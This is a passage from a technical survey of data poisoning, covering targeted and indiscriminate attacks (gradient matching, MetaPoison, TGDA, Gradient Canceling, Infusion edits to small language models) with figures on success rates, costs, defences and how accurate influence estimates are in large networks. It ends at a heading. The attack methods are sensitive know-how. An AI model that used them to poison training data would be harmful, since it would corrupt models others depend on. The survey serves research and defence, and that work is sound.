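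They also prove that if the steps are small enough, and from some point on the training gradient stays clearly within 90° of the attacker's gradient, A falls at every later step and its gradient approaches zero. The attack doesn't guarantee these conditions, because it aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, while the victim's training passes through many others. It also uses only the poisoning images, while the victim's gradient includes the clean ones too. Also, A could level off before the target changes label. A measurement on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, is better evidence. The average cosine stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but became negative after the early part of training on clean data.

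The dot product is the influence formula without the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang had shown that omitting this term can make harmful training images look helpful. The omission may matter less here, because the attacker is changing images to make the alignment as strong as possible, not ranking existing images by small differences.

The method saves a lot of computation because it needs only one trained model and calculates gradients only for the poisoning images. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, that would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Their own attack took less than four hours, and the attacker could use a publicly available model instead of training one.

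They altered 0.05% of the ImageNet training set, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the result gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. This figure comes from ten targets, with one model trained for each, so the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Against Cloud AutoML, they tested one target, altered 0.1% of the images, and allowed pixel changes of up to 32. The attacker's label was the model's first choice in one of five runs and among its top five in all of them.

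The attack's success depended heavily on whether the attacker anticipated the victim's training method. Many people train image models on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, a practice called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training set altered, augmentation cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied similar random changes while crafting the poison, the rate rose back to 91%. Attacking several images at once was harder. With the same 1% budget, the success rate was 90% for a single target but 36% per target when there were four.

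Geiping and colleagues also tested two defences on CIFAR-10. An outlier filter that removed 500 images caught 248 poisoned ones, while random removal would have caught about 200. Adding noise to the training gradients, a technique from privacy research, worked better, but reducing the attack's success to below 15% lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Searching for the model and the data together

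Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, avoid both unrolling and the inverse Hessian. Applied to a targeted attack, their method solves

> minimise over Dp and θ: A(θ) + (γ/2) ‖∇L(θ; Dc ∪ Dp)‖²

Koh and colleagues' gradient-sum attack also minimises the squared training gradient, but with θ fixed at the target parameters. Mehra and Hamm let θ vary too, so the attacker searches simultaneously for a harmful model and the data that would produce it. The weight γ starts small and grows, forcing the training gradient towards zero. Memory use doesn't increase with the number of steps. In a deep network, though, the search could settle on a peak or a saddle point, as in the one-parameter example, so Mehra and Hamm add a term early in the search that favours low training loss.

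Their main poisoning experiment provides little evidence about deep training because it retrained only the top layer of a network, which is a convex problem. The experiment added one image to a set of dog and fish images. The attack succeeded with smaller changes to the added image than feature collision used. Feature collision is a 2018 attack that alters a training image until a pretrained network represents it almost exactly as it represents the target.

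The method did better on a problem closer to the defender's task. Mehra and Hamm gave each training image an adjustable weight and chose the weights to reduce the loss on a small trusted set. They used 1,000 trusted digits and a training set in which half the labels were wrong. A network trained with the chosen weights reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 60.8% when all the data had equal weight and 94.6% when it used only the trusted images. But the wrong labels were simulated noise, and an attacker would choose errors that are harder to find.

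*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) addresses the attacker's uncertainty about which model the victim will train. The method considers small changes to one poisoned model's parameters and improves the poison for the change that weakens the attack most, whereas MetaPoison averages over many separately trained surrogates. It can be added to several existing attacks, and the paper reports that it also helps when the victim uses a different type of network. A victim that starts from other random parameters may still end up with a model far from those the attacker considered.

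### How much the test setting mattered

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, argued that published success rates depended too much on the experimental setup. They first reproduced two well-known attacks on networks that the victim adapts from an existing model. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time, and convex polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisoned images in the network's feature space, 88%. When they switched to stochastic gradient descent, the most common training method for image networks, and added data augmentation, the success rates fell to 51% and 19%. Just mirroring the target image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%.

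They also found that attacks can't be compared by the percentage of poisoned data alone. When they kept it at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates changed without a consistent pattern, and the more successful of two attacks could become the less successful one.

To make comparisons fairer, they set up a benchmark with random targets, the same limit on pixel changes (8), and ordinary training methods. The results for victims trained from scratch were:

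| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1% of images altered | TinyImageNet, 250 images altered |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | 26% | 32% |

Bullseye polytope is a later version of convex polytope. It had the highest score on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, but over only 25 trials, so its lead over gradient matching could be due to chance. Gradient matching was clearly ahead on CIFAR-10, where the figures come from 100 trials.

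Geiping and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 benchmark themselves, and gradient matching succeeded 30% of the time with one surrogate. That figure is an average over three types of victim network, and the attack worked on only 8% of victims of the type least like the surrogate. With six surrogates, two of each type, success on those victims rose to 35% and the average to 41%. So the objection holds for the older attacks, which almost never worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, but gradient matching remained a threat.

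Its success rate was still well below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues had reported for ResNet-18 in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16. Under the benchmark's limit of 8, the rate for ResNet-18 was 45% with one surrogate and 55% with four. The benchmark didn't include MetaPoison. Most of that attack's published results come from victim models trained without data augmentation, and in the one test where Huang and colleagues used augmentation, the success rate fell from 95% to 76%.

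## 2019–2026: How accurate influence estimates are in large models

The influence formula treats the Hessian as fixed, which causes little error when a defender removes one training point in ten thousand. But poisoned points usually come in groups, and removing a group also removes its contribution to the loss's curvature, so the remaining data constrain the parameters less than the formula assumes. Deep networks add further errors because their loss isn't convex and their Hessian is too large to store. Since 2019, researchers have measured these errors and found ways to reduce some of them.

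### Removing two points at once

Suppose the averaging model has eight clean points at 0 and two poisoning points at 10. The trained average is 2, and removing both poisoning points lowers it to 0, a change of −2.00. Each poisoning point has a gradient of 2 − 10 = −8 and a weight of 1/10, so the influence formula estimates a change of −0.80 for each and −1.60 for the pair.

The formula always estimates a group's effect as the sum of the estimates for its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this comes from the approximation, and that the true effects of removing points don't add up this way. As with a single point, the estimate falls short because the formula holds the curvature fixed. Removing the pair leaves only 8/10 of the curvature, and dividing the estimate of −1.60 by 0.8 gives exactly −2.00.

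This correction is a single Newton step using the Hessian of the remaining data. It is exact for the averaging model because the loss is quadratic. With non-quadratic losses, the Hessian also changes as the parameters move, so one step is approximate.

In the averaging model, the estimate is too small by the fraction of the data removed, so removing 3% of the points makes it 3% too small. The error can be much larger in a model with many parameters. If thirty poisoning emails are a tiny part of the training set but almost the only ones that contain a certain word, removing them leaves almost nothing to constrain that word's parameter.

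Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured the error in influence estimates when groups of points are removed from real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each, with 0.25% to 25% of the training points in each group. To make the estimates fail, they mostly chose groups of similar points, such as emails with similar word counts, or points with a large influence on the same test example. They then retrained the models without each group.

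The estimates were often far too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means identical orderings and about 0 means unrelated ones. A Newton step for the whole group matched retraining closely on most of the datasets.

The exception was groups whose removal lowers test loss, as removing poison should. Estimates for these groups weren't reliably too small. In the averaging model with a test point at 0, for example, test loss is 2.00 before the removal and its gradient is 2, so the formula predicts a fall of 2 × 1.60 = 3.20, which is more than the whole loss. The formula underestimates how far the parameter moves, but it overestimates the fall in loss because it doesn't account for test loss flattening as the model approaches the test point.

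Koh, Ang and colleagues also studied 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, where each worker's contributions form a natural group. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing a worker was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the type of text. A defender who suspects one contributor is in a similar position.

However, the crowdworkers weren't trying to deceive anyone. Koh, Ang and colleagues proved that influence estimates aren't guaranteed to order groups well, and built artificial data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs for some groups. An attacker who knows that the defender uses influence functions could look for such groups.

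### Rescaling each point's score

A Newton step for a group needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, which is too slow for a search. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, take the Newton step for each point separately and add up the results:

> estimated parameter change = sum over the points z in the group of H₋z⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; z)
>
> where: H₋z = the Hessian of the total loss on every training point except z

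In the averaging model, removing one poisoning point leaves 9/10 of the curvature, so its rescaled score is −0.80 ÷ 0.9 = −0.89. The two points' scores add up to −1.78. Some error remains because each score accounts for the curvature lost with its own point but not with the other.

To estimate the change in test loss, Rubinstein and Hopkins recalculate the loss at the estimated parameters instead of multiplying by its gradient. This made little difference in their experiments, but in the averaging model it avoids the impossible fall of 3.20:

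| Method | Change in the average | Change in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence | −1.60 | −1.92 |
| Sum of single-point Newton steps | −1.78 | −1.98 |
| One Newton step for the pair | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Retraining | −2.00 | −2.00 |

For logistic regression, the rescaled score doesn't require a new inverse. It is the ordinary score divided by 1 − h, where

> h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x

Here p is the model's predicted probability for the point, and H is the Hessian of the total loss. The point's leverage, h, is the share of the model's resistance to changing its prediction for x that comes from that point. Each point in the averaging example has a leverage of 0.1. A point with a leverage of 0.8 has a rescaled score five times its ordinary score.

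Calculating h takes one multiplication by the inverse Hessian for each training point. Rubinstein and Hopkins could store the inverse because their models had at most a few thousand parameters, and the extra time was negligible. In a large network, each multiplication would have to be approximated separately, so the defender could no longer solve once for all training points.

They compared both estimates with the results of retraining after removing 0.1% to 5% of the training points, using datasets of images, emails and sound recordings. The models were logistic regressions, most of them trained on features from existing neural networks. On all five datasets, the rescaled estimates were much closer to the retraining results than ordinary influence estimates were, although they still had visible errors on the sound recordings. On photographs of cats and dogs, ordinary influence estimates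 ranked the groups of removed points in the wrong order. The two estimates agreed when there were many more training points than parameters or when regularisation was strong, because no single point then has much leverage.

This also helps explain the high rank correlations that Koh, Ang and colleagues found. If all points have similar leverage, ordinary influence underestimates their effects by a similar factor, so their order stays the same.

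Rubinstein and Hopkins then tested both estimates on a poisoned photograph. The attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph of a car as a truck, and adds that photograph to the training set with the label "truck". The ordinary formula tended to underestimate how much removing the photograph would change the model's output for it, while the rescaled estimate was close. The model had 2,048 features and 9,600 training images, so a single photograph could have high leverage. The model also fits the wrong label fairly well after training on it, which makes the photograph's gradient small and its ordinary score misleadingly low.

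Rescaling helps little when an attacker adds many copies of one poisoning point. Thirty copies together supply at most all of the curvature in their direction, so each has a leverage of at most 1/30, and rescaling raises its score by at most 3.4%. If each has a leverage of 0.03, a Newton step for all thirty gives ten times the ordinary estimate, while rescaling raises that estimate by only 3%. This case is realistic because attackers of two-class linear models need only two distinct points.

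The theorem behind the method excludes such attacks by assuming that different points pull the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions. For random data, it guarantees that the method's estimate closely matches the group's Newton step if the group is much smaller than n ÷ √d, where n is the number of training points and d is the number of parameters. With 9,600 points and 2,048 parameters, that is about 212 points, ignoring constants. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence required a group smaller than n ÷ d², which here is less than one point. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

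### Larger networks

All of these models are convex. For deep networks, the main early evidence was Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 on a network with 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on larger ones. For each chosen test image, they took the 40 training images with the most influence, removed them one at a time, and continued training from the existing parameters. The rank correlations with the estimates were:

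| Network | Digits, worst-fitted test image | Digits, typical test image | CIFAR-10, worst-fitted test image | CIFAR-10, typical test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from a single test image, so small differences could be due to chance, but the estimates clearly get worse in the larger networks. In a further experiment with the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it was much lower for training images of modest influence than for the most influential ones.

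Approximating the inverse Hessian explains only part of this. Basu and colleagues also trained a network on measurements of iris flowers, and it was small enough for them to calculate the exact inverse. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a common form of regularisation, and 0.51 without it. Making the network wider or deeper also lowered the correlation. But weight decay doesn't always help, since several of the CIFAR-10 networks gave better estimates without it.

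For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. The formula may be only partly responsible. When they trained the same model for two more passes over the full dataset, without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of one training image in 1.2 million. They suggested testing the estimates on groups of images, whose effects would be easier to measure.

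### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are often accurate, but for something other than the effect of retraining from scratch. Retraining a deep network from random parameters can lead to a different minimum, whereas an influence function describes small movements around the existing model. Damping also penalises movement away from the existing parameters. If the original training stopped early, retraining to a later point also includes the effect of the extra training.

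Bae and colleagues defined a quantity that takes all of this into account, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the θ that solves

> minimise over θ: average of D(θ, θ̂) over the training points − (1/n) ℓ(θ; z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on its training data. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures the distance between the old and new predictions in a way that matches the loss function. If the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared difference between them. The second term subtracts the loss on z, as if z had been removed from the training set, and the third penalises changes in the parameters. Together, the terms define how this particular model would change if it were no longer fitted to z but otherwise kept its predictions and parameters as close as possible to their current values.

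The true labels matter only for z. For every other training point, the model is trained to reproduce its own earlier prediction, even if that was wrong, so further training does not improve the model.

Suppose training of the averaging model, which has eight points at 0 and two poisoning points at 10, stops at 1.5 instead of 2. Retraining to completion without the poisoning points moves the average to 0, a change of −1.50. Finishing training on all ten points would have raised the average by 0.50, so removing the two points accounts for a change of −2.00. The proximal Bregman response for removing both points, without damping, is about −2.1, much closer to the effect of the removal alone than to the −1.50 change.

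To test the estimates against both questions, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training images, one at a time, from networks trained on handwritten digits. The rank correlations with the influence estimates were:

| Network | Retraining from the original random start | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
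| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The near-zero correlations in the first column are partly due to the choice of images. A random digit has almost no effect on the model, so the differences between training runs are mostly noise. Basu and colleagues used the most influential images, which made agreement easier.

Bae and colleagues argue that answering the new question is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, and suggest using the estimates for poisoning attacks too. The estimates are more relevant when the victim continues training an existing model. They are less suitable when the victim trains from scratch, because the attacker then needs to predict the result of a new training run. A defender who plans to delete suspicious data and retrain needs to predict this too.

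The effect of removing a group of training points is difficult to estimate even when the target is the proximal Bregman response instead of the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the formula's linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the training data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) formulates the proximal Bregman response for a whole group and uses it, instead of retraining, to judge group estimates. Good results on such a test would not show what happens when a defender deletes the group and retrains the model.

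### Making the Hessian small enough

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) calculated influence for language models with 810 million or more parameters, taking the proximal Bregman response as their target. They first replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps only the curvature from the loss function, not from the network itself. It has no negative curvature, so a little damping makes it invertible.

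It is still far too large to store, since a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, which treats each layer separately and exploits the form of its gradients. For one example, the gradient of the parameter linking input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ, where a is the list of the layer's inputs and s is the gradient of the loss at its outputs. The curvature then consists of averages of products of these gradients, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The basic method, K-FAC, splits each average in two:

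> average of (aᵢaₖ × sⱼsₗ) ≈ (average of aᵢaₖ) × (average of sⱼsₗ)

All the averages on the right fit into two tables, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, for a total of two million entries instead of the 10¹² in the layer's full matrix. Inverting the two tables separately gives the inverse of the whole approximation and takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹⁸.

The split is inaccurate when large inputs tend to occur with large output gradients. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and a² and s² are both 1 for half of the examples and both 3 for the other half. The average of a²s² is 5, but the product of the separate averages is 4. To correct this, EK-FAC uses the two tables only to choose directions in parameter space, then measures the average squared gradient along each direction, which is 5 here. To apply the inverse, it adds the damping constant to each measured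 value and divides by the result.

Preparing these tables takes a pass over data, but the analyst can then reuse them for every behaviour they want to trace. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025), preparation took about 1.2 hours for a language model with some 1.6 million parameters in its main layers, and each estimate took 3.6 seconds. EK-FAC had the best trade-off between accuracy and speed of the methods compared. Leaving out the attention layers reduced the time for each estimate to 2.6 seconds but lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52.

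Faster influence estimates don't always give the highest scores to the documents an investigator is looking for. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three approximations, including K-FAC, by retraining GPT-2-type language models on controlled selections of text, with up to 5.6 billion training tokens. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant to the model's output, but they didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. A defender who reads only the highest-scoring examples may therefore find text that looks harmless, and can't tell from its appearance whether the score is wrong.

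### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian. In deep networks, the parameters can move in some directions without changing the training loss. The Hessian has no curvature in those directions, so it has no inverse. The method instead takes many random samples of parameters near the trained model, favouring those with low training loss, and records the loss of each training point and test point at every sample.

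If a training point's loss tends to be high when the test loss is low, fitting that point tends to raise the test loss, so removing it should lower the test loss. The covariance between the two losses estimates the size of this effect. The sampled parameters spread widely in flat directions and stay close together in steep ones, so they provide the information that would otherwise come from the inverse Hessian.

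In the averaging model, sampled values of θ would have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1/10. Near θ = 2, the loss on a poisoning point at 10 has a slope of −8, and the loss on a test point at 0 has a slope of 2. The covariance of the two losses is therefore about −8 × 2 × 1/10 = −1.6. Ordinary influence gives the same estimate for the change in test loss from removing one poisoning point.

The paper reports that this method matches the best classical influence estimates and can handle models with billions of parameters. It is most useful for detailed questions about a few outputs, when the preparation EK-FAC requires wouldn't be worthwhile. But the samples come from near one trained model, so they give no direct information about the models that retraining from scratch might produce.

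### Editing training data with influence estimates

Defenders can use these estimates to search for poison, as the 2024 method Delta-Influence does. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses them for an attack that edits existing training data. The attacker has a surrogate model and a sample of similar training data, and may alter a small number of examples without adding any that openly show the desired behaviour.

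Their method scales up Koh and Liang's attack on dog and fish photographs. The attacker first chooses a number to change, such as the probability the model assigns to "ship" for a photograph of a car. EK-FAC then estimates which training examples most affect this number. The attacker selects 100 of them and edits them in small steps, as Koh and Liang did, and the model then trains on the edited data.

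On CIFAR-10, Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of 45,000 training images (0.2%) for each attack. They targeted each of the ten classes in turn for 200 test images, making 2,000 attacks on a small ResNet. The probability of the target class rose every time, by an average of 23 percentage points, and the share of attacks in which the model predicted that class rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because one of the ten classes was always the model's existing prediction. Of the 1,800 attempts to change a prediction, 547 (30%) succeeded.

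Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and choosing the images at random made the attack much weaker, so the influence estimates contributed. Infusion also did better than replacing one training image with a copy of the test image and its false label. Replacing 100 images this way was more effective than Infusion overall, though not in every case. However, the copies would be much easier for a defender to notice.

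The victim models in these experiments trained for nine passes over the clean data before the edited images were introduced in a tenth pass. This is a much easier test than in *Witches' Brew*, where the victim models trained on the poison from the start. It also suits the influence estimates, since one more pass keeps the model close to the one for which the attacker calculated them.

Edits made for one type of network sometimes worked on another. Rosser and colleagues tested a ResNet and a simple convolutional network on 300 combinations of images and classes and found weak transfer in both directions, generally stronger from the convolutional network to the ResNet. The edits often raised the probability of the chosen class by 20 to 50 percentage points, while random noise raised it by at most 10. Results varied a lot between classes. The published comparison shows the best changes, so the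 typical effect was probably smaller.

The attack was weaker on language models. In one experiment, a transformer with 4.8 million parameters learned to encrypt text by shifting each letter a given number of places. The attacker wanted it to use a different shift from the one in the prompt. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of the 30,000 training examples. In one case with a 29-letter alphabet, the chosen wrong shift gained more probability than any other, but the model still gave the correct shift a probability close to 1. They also altered the numbers that represent each letter inside the model, which a real attacker who supplies text couldn't do.

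Across 1,517 combinations of shifts and two alphabet sizes, the attack mainly strengthened tendencies the model already had. With a 26-letter alphabet, it worked better when the two shifts differed by an even number. Transformers often solve this kind of arithmetic with repeating patterns, and Rosser and colleagues think the attack exploits patterns that fit evenly into 26. The attack was less successful with a 29-letter alphabet, where no such pattern fits because 29 is prime. An attacker may therefore find it easier to bring out a behaviour a model has partly learned than to introduce a new one.

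The most realistic test used actual changes to text. A language model with 8 million parameters trained on 2.12 million short children's stories. The attacker edited 100 of the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps to try to make the model predict one animal in place of another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". The target animal's probability rose, and by more than those of the non-target animals, but it overtook the original animal's in only about 0.1% of positions. The edits changed about 19 tokens in each edited story, or a tenth of its text, which a human reader would probably notice.

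When Rosser and colleagues trained the image classifier on the edited data for longer, up to a full run of ten passes from scratch, the effect generally shrank. They conclude that there is no good evidence that the current attacks would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning. They suggest that future work could estimate influence through the whole training process, so that an attacker could look for edits whose effects last.

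## 2022–2026: Computing gradients through a whole training run

By 2022, researchers had shown that targeted attacks could work on deep networks, but attempts to lower a network's overall accuracy had mostly failed. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, compared several older attacks with a new one, TGDA, on the standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. With ε = 0.03, the models lost this much accuracy, in percentage points:

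| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network | Time to attack the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | none |
| Saddle-point | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 hours |
| Improved saddle-point | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 hours |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 hours |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 hours |

A negative number means accuracy rose. Even when the attacker added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the two networks lost at most 0.1 points of accuracy. Some earlier attacks had looked more effective partly because the training sets were small. With poison fixed at 3%, two older attacks on the digits 1 and 7 became less effective as the training set grew.

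### The attacker moves first

Lu and colleagues describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poisoning points, and the victim follows by training on them. This is the same bilevel problem as before, with more emphasis on the order of the moves. When Lu and colleagues reversed that order in their algorithm, the convolutional network lost only 0.47 points.

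In total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), the attacker keeps a copy of the victim's model and alternates between one update of the poison and twenty ordinary training steps on the copy. The poison update uses Koh and Liang's formula for moving a training point. The copy is only roughly at the minimum that the formula requires, but the attacker never has to retrain from scratch between updates. Without the training steps, the three-layer network lost only 0.02 points instead of 1.50.

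The attacker also uses a second network, which takes real training images with their labels and outputs altered versions. The attacker updates this network's parameters instead of adjusting each image separately, so one update changes every poisoning image and the running time doesn't grow with their number. The attacker first trains the second network to reproduce its input, which keeps the altered images close to real ones.

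On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.5 points at ε = 0.03, compared with 2.1 for MetaPoison adapted to the same goal. TGDA took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. It could therefore harm deep networks, but the damage was small for so much computation.

### How much poison a target model needs

These weak results could mean that the attacks were poor, or that a small amount of poison can't do much against the clean data. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) investigated this by comparing poisoning with an attack that overwrites a model's parameters directly. Changing the convolutional network's parameters by at most half their original size lowered its accuracy by 24.8 points. TGDA had changed them by more than that but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. The comparison showed that much less accurate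 models existed closer to the original than the one TGDA produced, but not whether poisoned data could make a victim learn one.

As in the earlier attacks with target parameters θ*, the poison must cancel the clean gradient at θ*. Taking the dot product of that condition with θ* leaves an equation between single numbers:

> θ* · ∇L(θ*; Dc) + ε θ* · ∇L(θ*; Dp) = 0

The product θ* · ∇ℓ(θ*; z) is the rate at which the loss on z rises as all the parameters grow in proportion. For a point in logistic regression with label y and inputs x, write m = y θ*·x, which is positive if the target model classifies the point correctly. The product is then

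> −m ÷ (1 + eᵐ)

It has no upper limit, but it never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches at m = 1.28. A harmful target usually makes confident mistakes on the clean data, so the clean loss would fall if its parameters shrank, and the clean product is positive. The poison must supply an equal negative amount, but each point can contribute at most 0.28. This gives a minimum poisoning fraction:

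> ε ≥ θ* · ∇L(θ*; Dc) ÷ 0.28

In a one-parameter model where every clean point has yx = 1, any negative θ* gets all the clean points wrong. For θ* = −1, the clean product is 0.73 and the threshold is 2.6, so the attacker needs 2.6 poisoning points for every clean one. For θ* = −0.01, the product is 0.005 and the threshold is 0.018. The second model is just as inaccurate but far less confident, which makes it a much easier target.

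But reaching it with so little poison requires points with yx = −128, far outside the range of the clean data. If yx must stay between −1 and 1, the attacker needs slightly more poisoning points than clean ones. The threshold is therefore exact for logistic regression only if the attacker can put points anywhere. If the points are restricted, the threshold is still a minimum, but the attacker may need far more poison.

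Least-squares regression has no such threshold. In the averaging model, for example, the gradient θ − x can be as large as the attacker likes, so one distant point can move the average to any value.

For neural networks, Lu and colleagues apply the same argument to the final layer. This gives a necessary but not sufficient condition, because the poison must also cancel the gradients of the other layers. The proven minimum is lower when there are more classes, but their experiments used the two-class formula because it predicted the results better. For ten classes, that formula gives about four times the proven minimum, so the thresholds they report for networks are rules of thumb.

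### Gradient Canceling

Their attack, Gradient Canceling, takes the overwritten model as its target. It starts with copies of random clean images and changes their pixels by gradient descent to bring the combined gradient at θ* close to zero. This extends Koh and colleagues' gradient-sum attack to any differentiable loss. The labels stay fixed, and the attacker trains no further models until the final test. The losses of accuracy, again in percentage points, were:

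| Data and model | Target model | Estimated threshold for ε | Gradient Canceling, ε = 0.03 | Gradient Canceling, ε = 1 | TGDA, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 70.9 | 1.15 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Digits, three-layer network | 20.0 | 2.48 | 6.1 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 24.8 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 5.5 |
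| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 1.08 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 4.4 |

Reproducing the target model took roughly as much poison as clean data, or more, but 3% poison caused 30% to 63% of the target's damage. The threshold is for reproducing that particular model, and a victim model that only partly matches it can still perform badly.

The Gradient Canceling figures also come from images whose pixel values could fall outside the valid range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the digit images to the range of the clean data, the loss at ε = 0.03 fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the convolutional network and from 6.1 to 3.3 for the three-layer one. Sever, a defence that removes points with unusual gradients, further reduced the convolutional network's loss under the clipped attack to 4.4 points.

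### Going back through every step

Gradient Canceling looks for data that make the gradient zero at θ*, but doesn't check whether training would reach θ*. Unrolling the victim's training avoids this problem, but MetaPoison could unroll only two steps at a time. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to differentiate through thousands of steps.

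Their method, REPLAY, works with the optimiser state sₜ. This contains the model's parameters after t steps and anything else the training method remembers, such as a running average of past gradients. Each training step turns one state into the next:

> sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, Dp)

Let V be the loss on a validation set after the last step, T, and let aₜ be the rate at which V changes with the state sₜ. The calculation starts with a_T, which is the ordinary gradient of V at the end of training, and uses the chain rule to work backwards:

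> aₜ = aₜ₊₁ × (rate at which sₜ₊₁ changes with sₜ)
>
> metagradient = sum over all steps of aₜ₊₁ × (rate at which sₜ₊₁ changes with Dp while sₜ stays fixed)

The first line carries the effect on V back by one step. The second sums the poison's direct influence at each step, weighted by how much that influence matters for the final model.

In a deep network, the rate in the first line depends on the Hessian at the current parameters, so the calculation needs the state from every step, in reverse order. Storing every state quickly becomes impractical. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for each parameter, so one state of a billion-parameter model contains three billion numbers. At four bytes each, they take 12 gigabytes, and 1,000 states take 12 terabytes.

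Back-gradient optimisation had avoided storing every training state by undoing the updates, but rounding errors build up, and many standard training methods can't be reversed exactly. REPLAY instead saves a few states and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. If the data order and all other random choices stay the same, restarting from a saved state reproduces the original run.

In a run of 1,000 steps, for example, REPLAY first saves the state at every hundredth step from 0 to 900. It then restarts from step 900 and saves every tenth state up to 990. From 990, it trains again and saves every state up to 999. It works backwards through these last steps, deletes their states, and restarts from 980 to recover the previous ten. After finishing all the steps from 900 onwards, it goes back to 800 and does the same.

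With k saved states at each level, Engstrom and colleagues give the cost as

> training runs = 1 + log_k(T)
>
> stored states ≈ k × log_k(T)

In this example, k = 10 and log₁₀(1,000) = 3. The three levels of spacing (100, 10 and 1) each take about one run's worth of steps, in addition to the original training run. The choice of k trades computation for memory:

| k | Training runs for 1,000 steps | Stored states |
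|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 20 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 |
| 32 | 3 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |

For the model with a billion parameters, storing only 30 states takes 360 gigabytes instead of 12 terabytes. The number of runs doesn't include the backward calculation itself, which differentiates through steps that already contain a gradient. Differentiating through each step takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary gradient calculation, and existing software speeds this up less than it does normal training. Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY on models with up to 2 billion parameters.

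### Why an exact gradient can be useless

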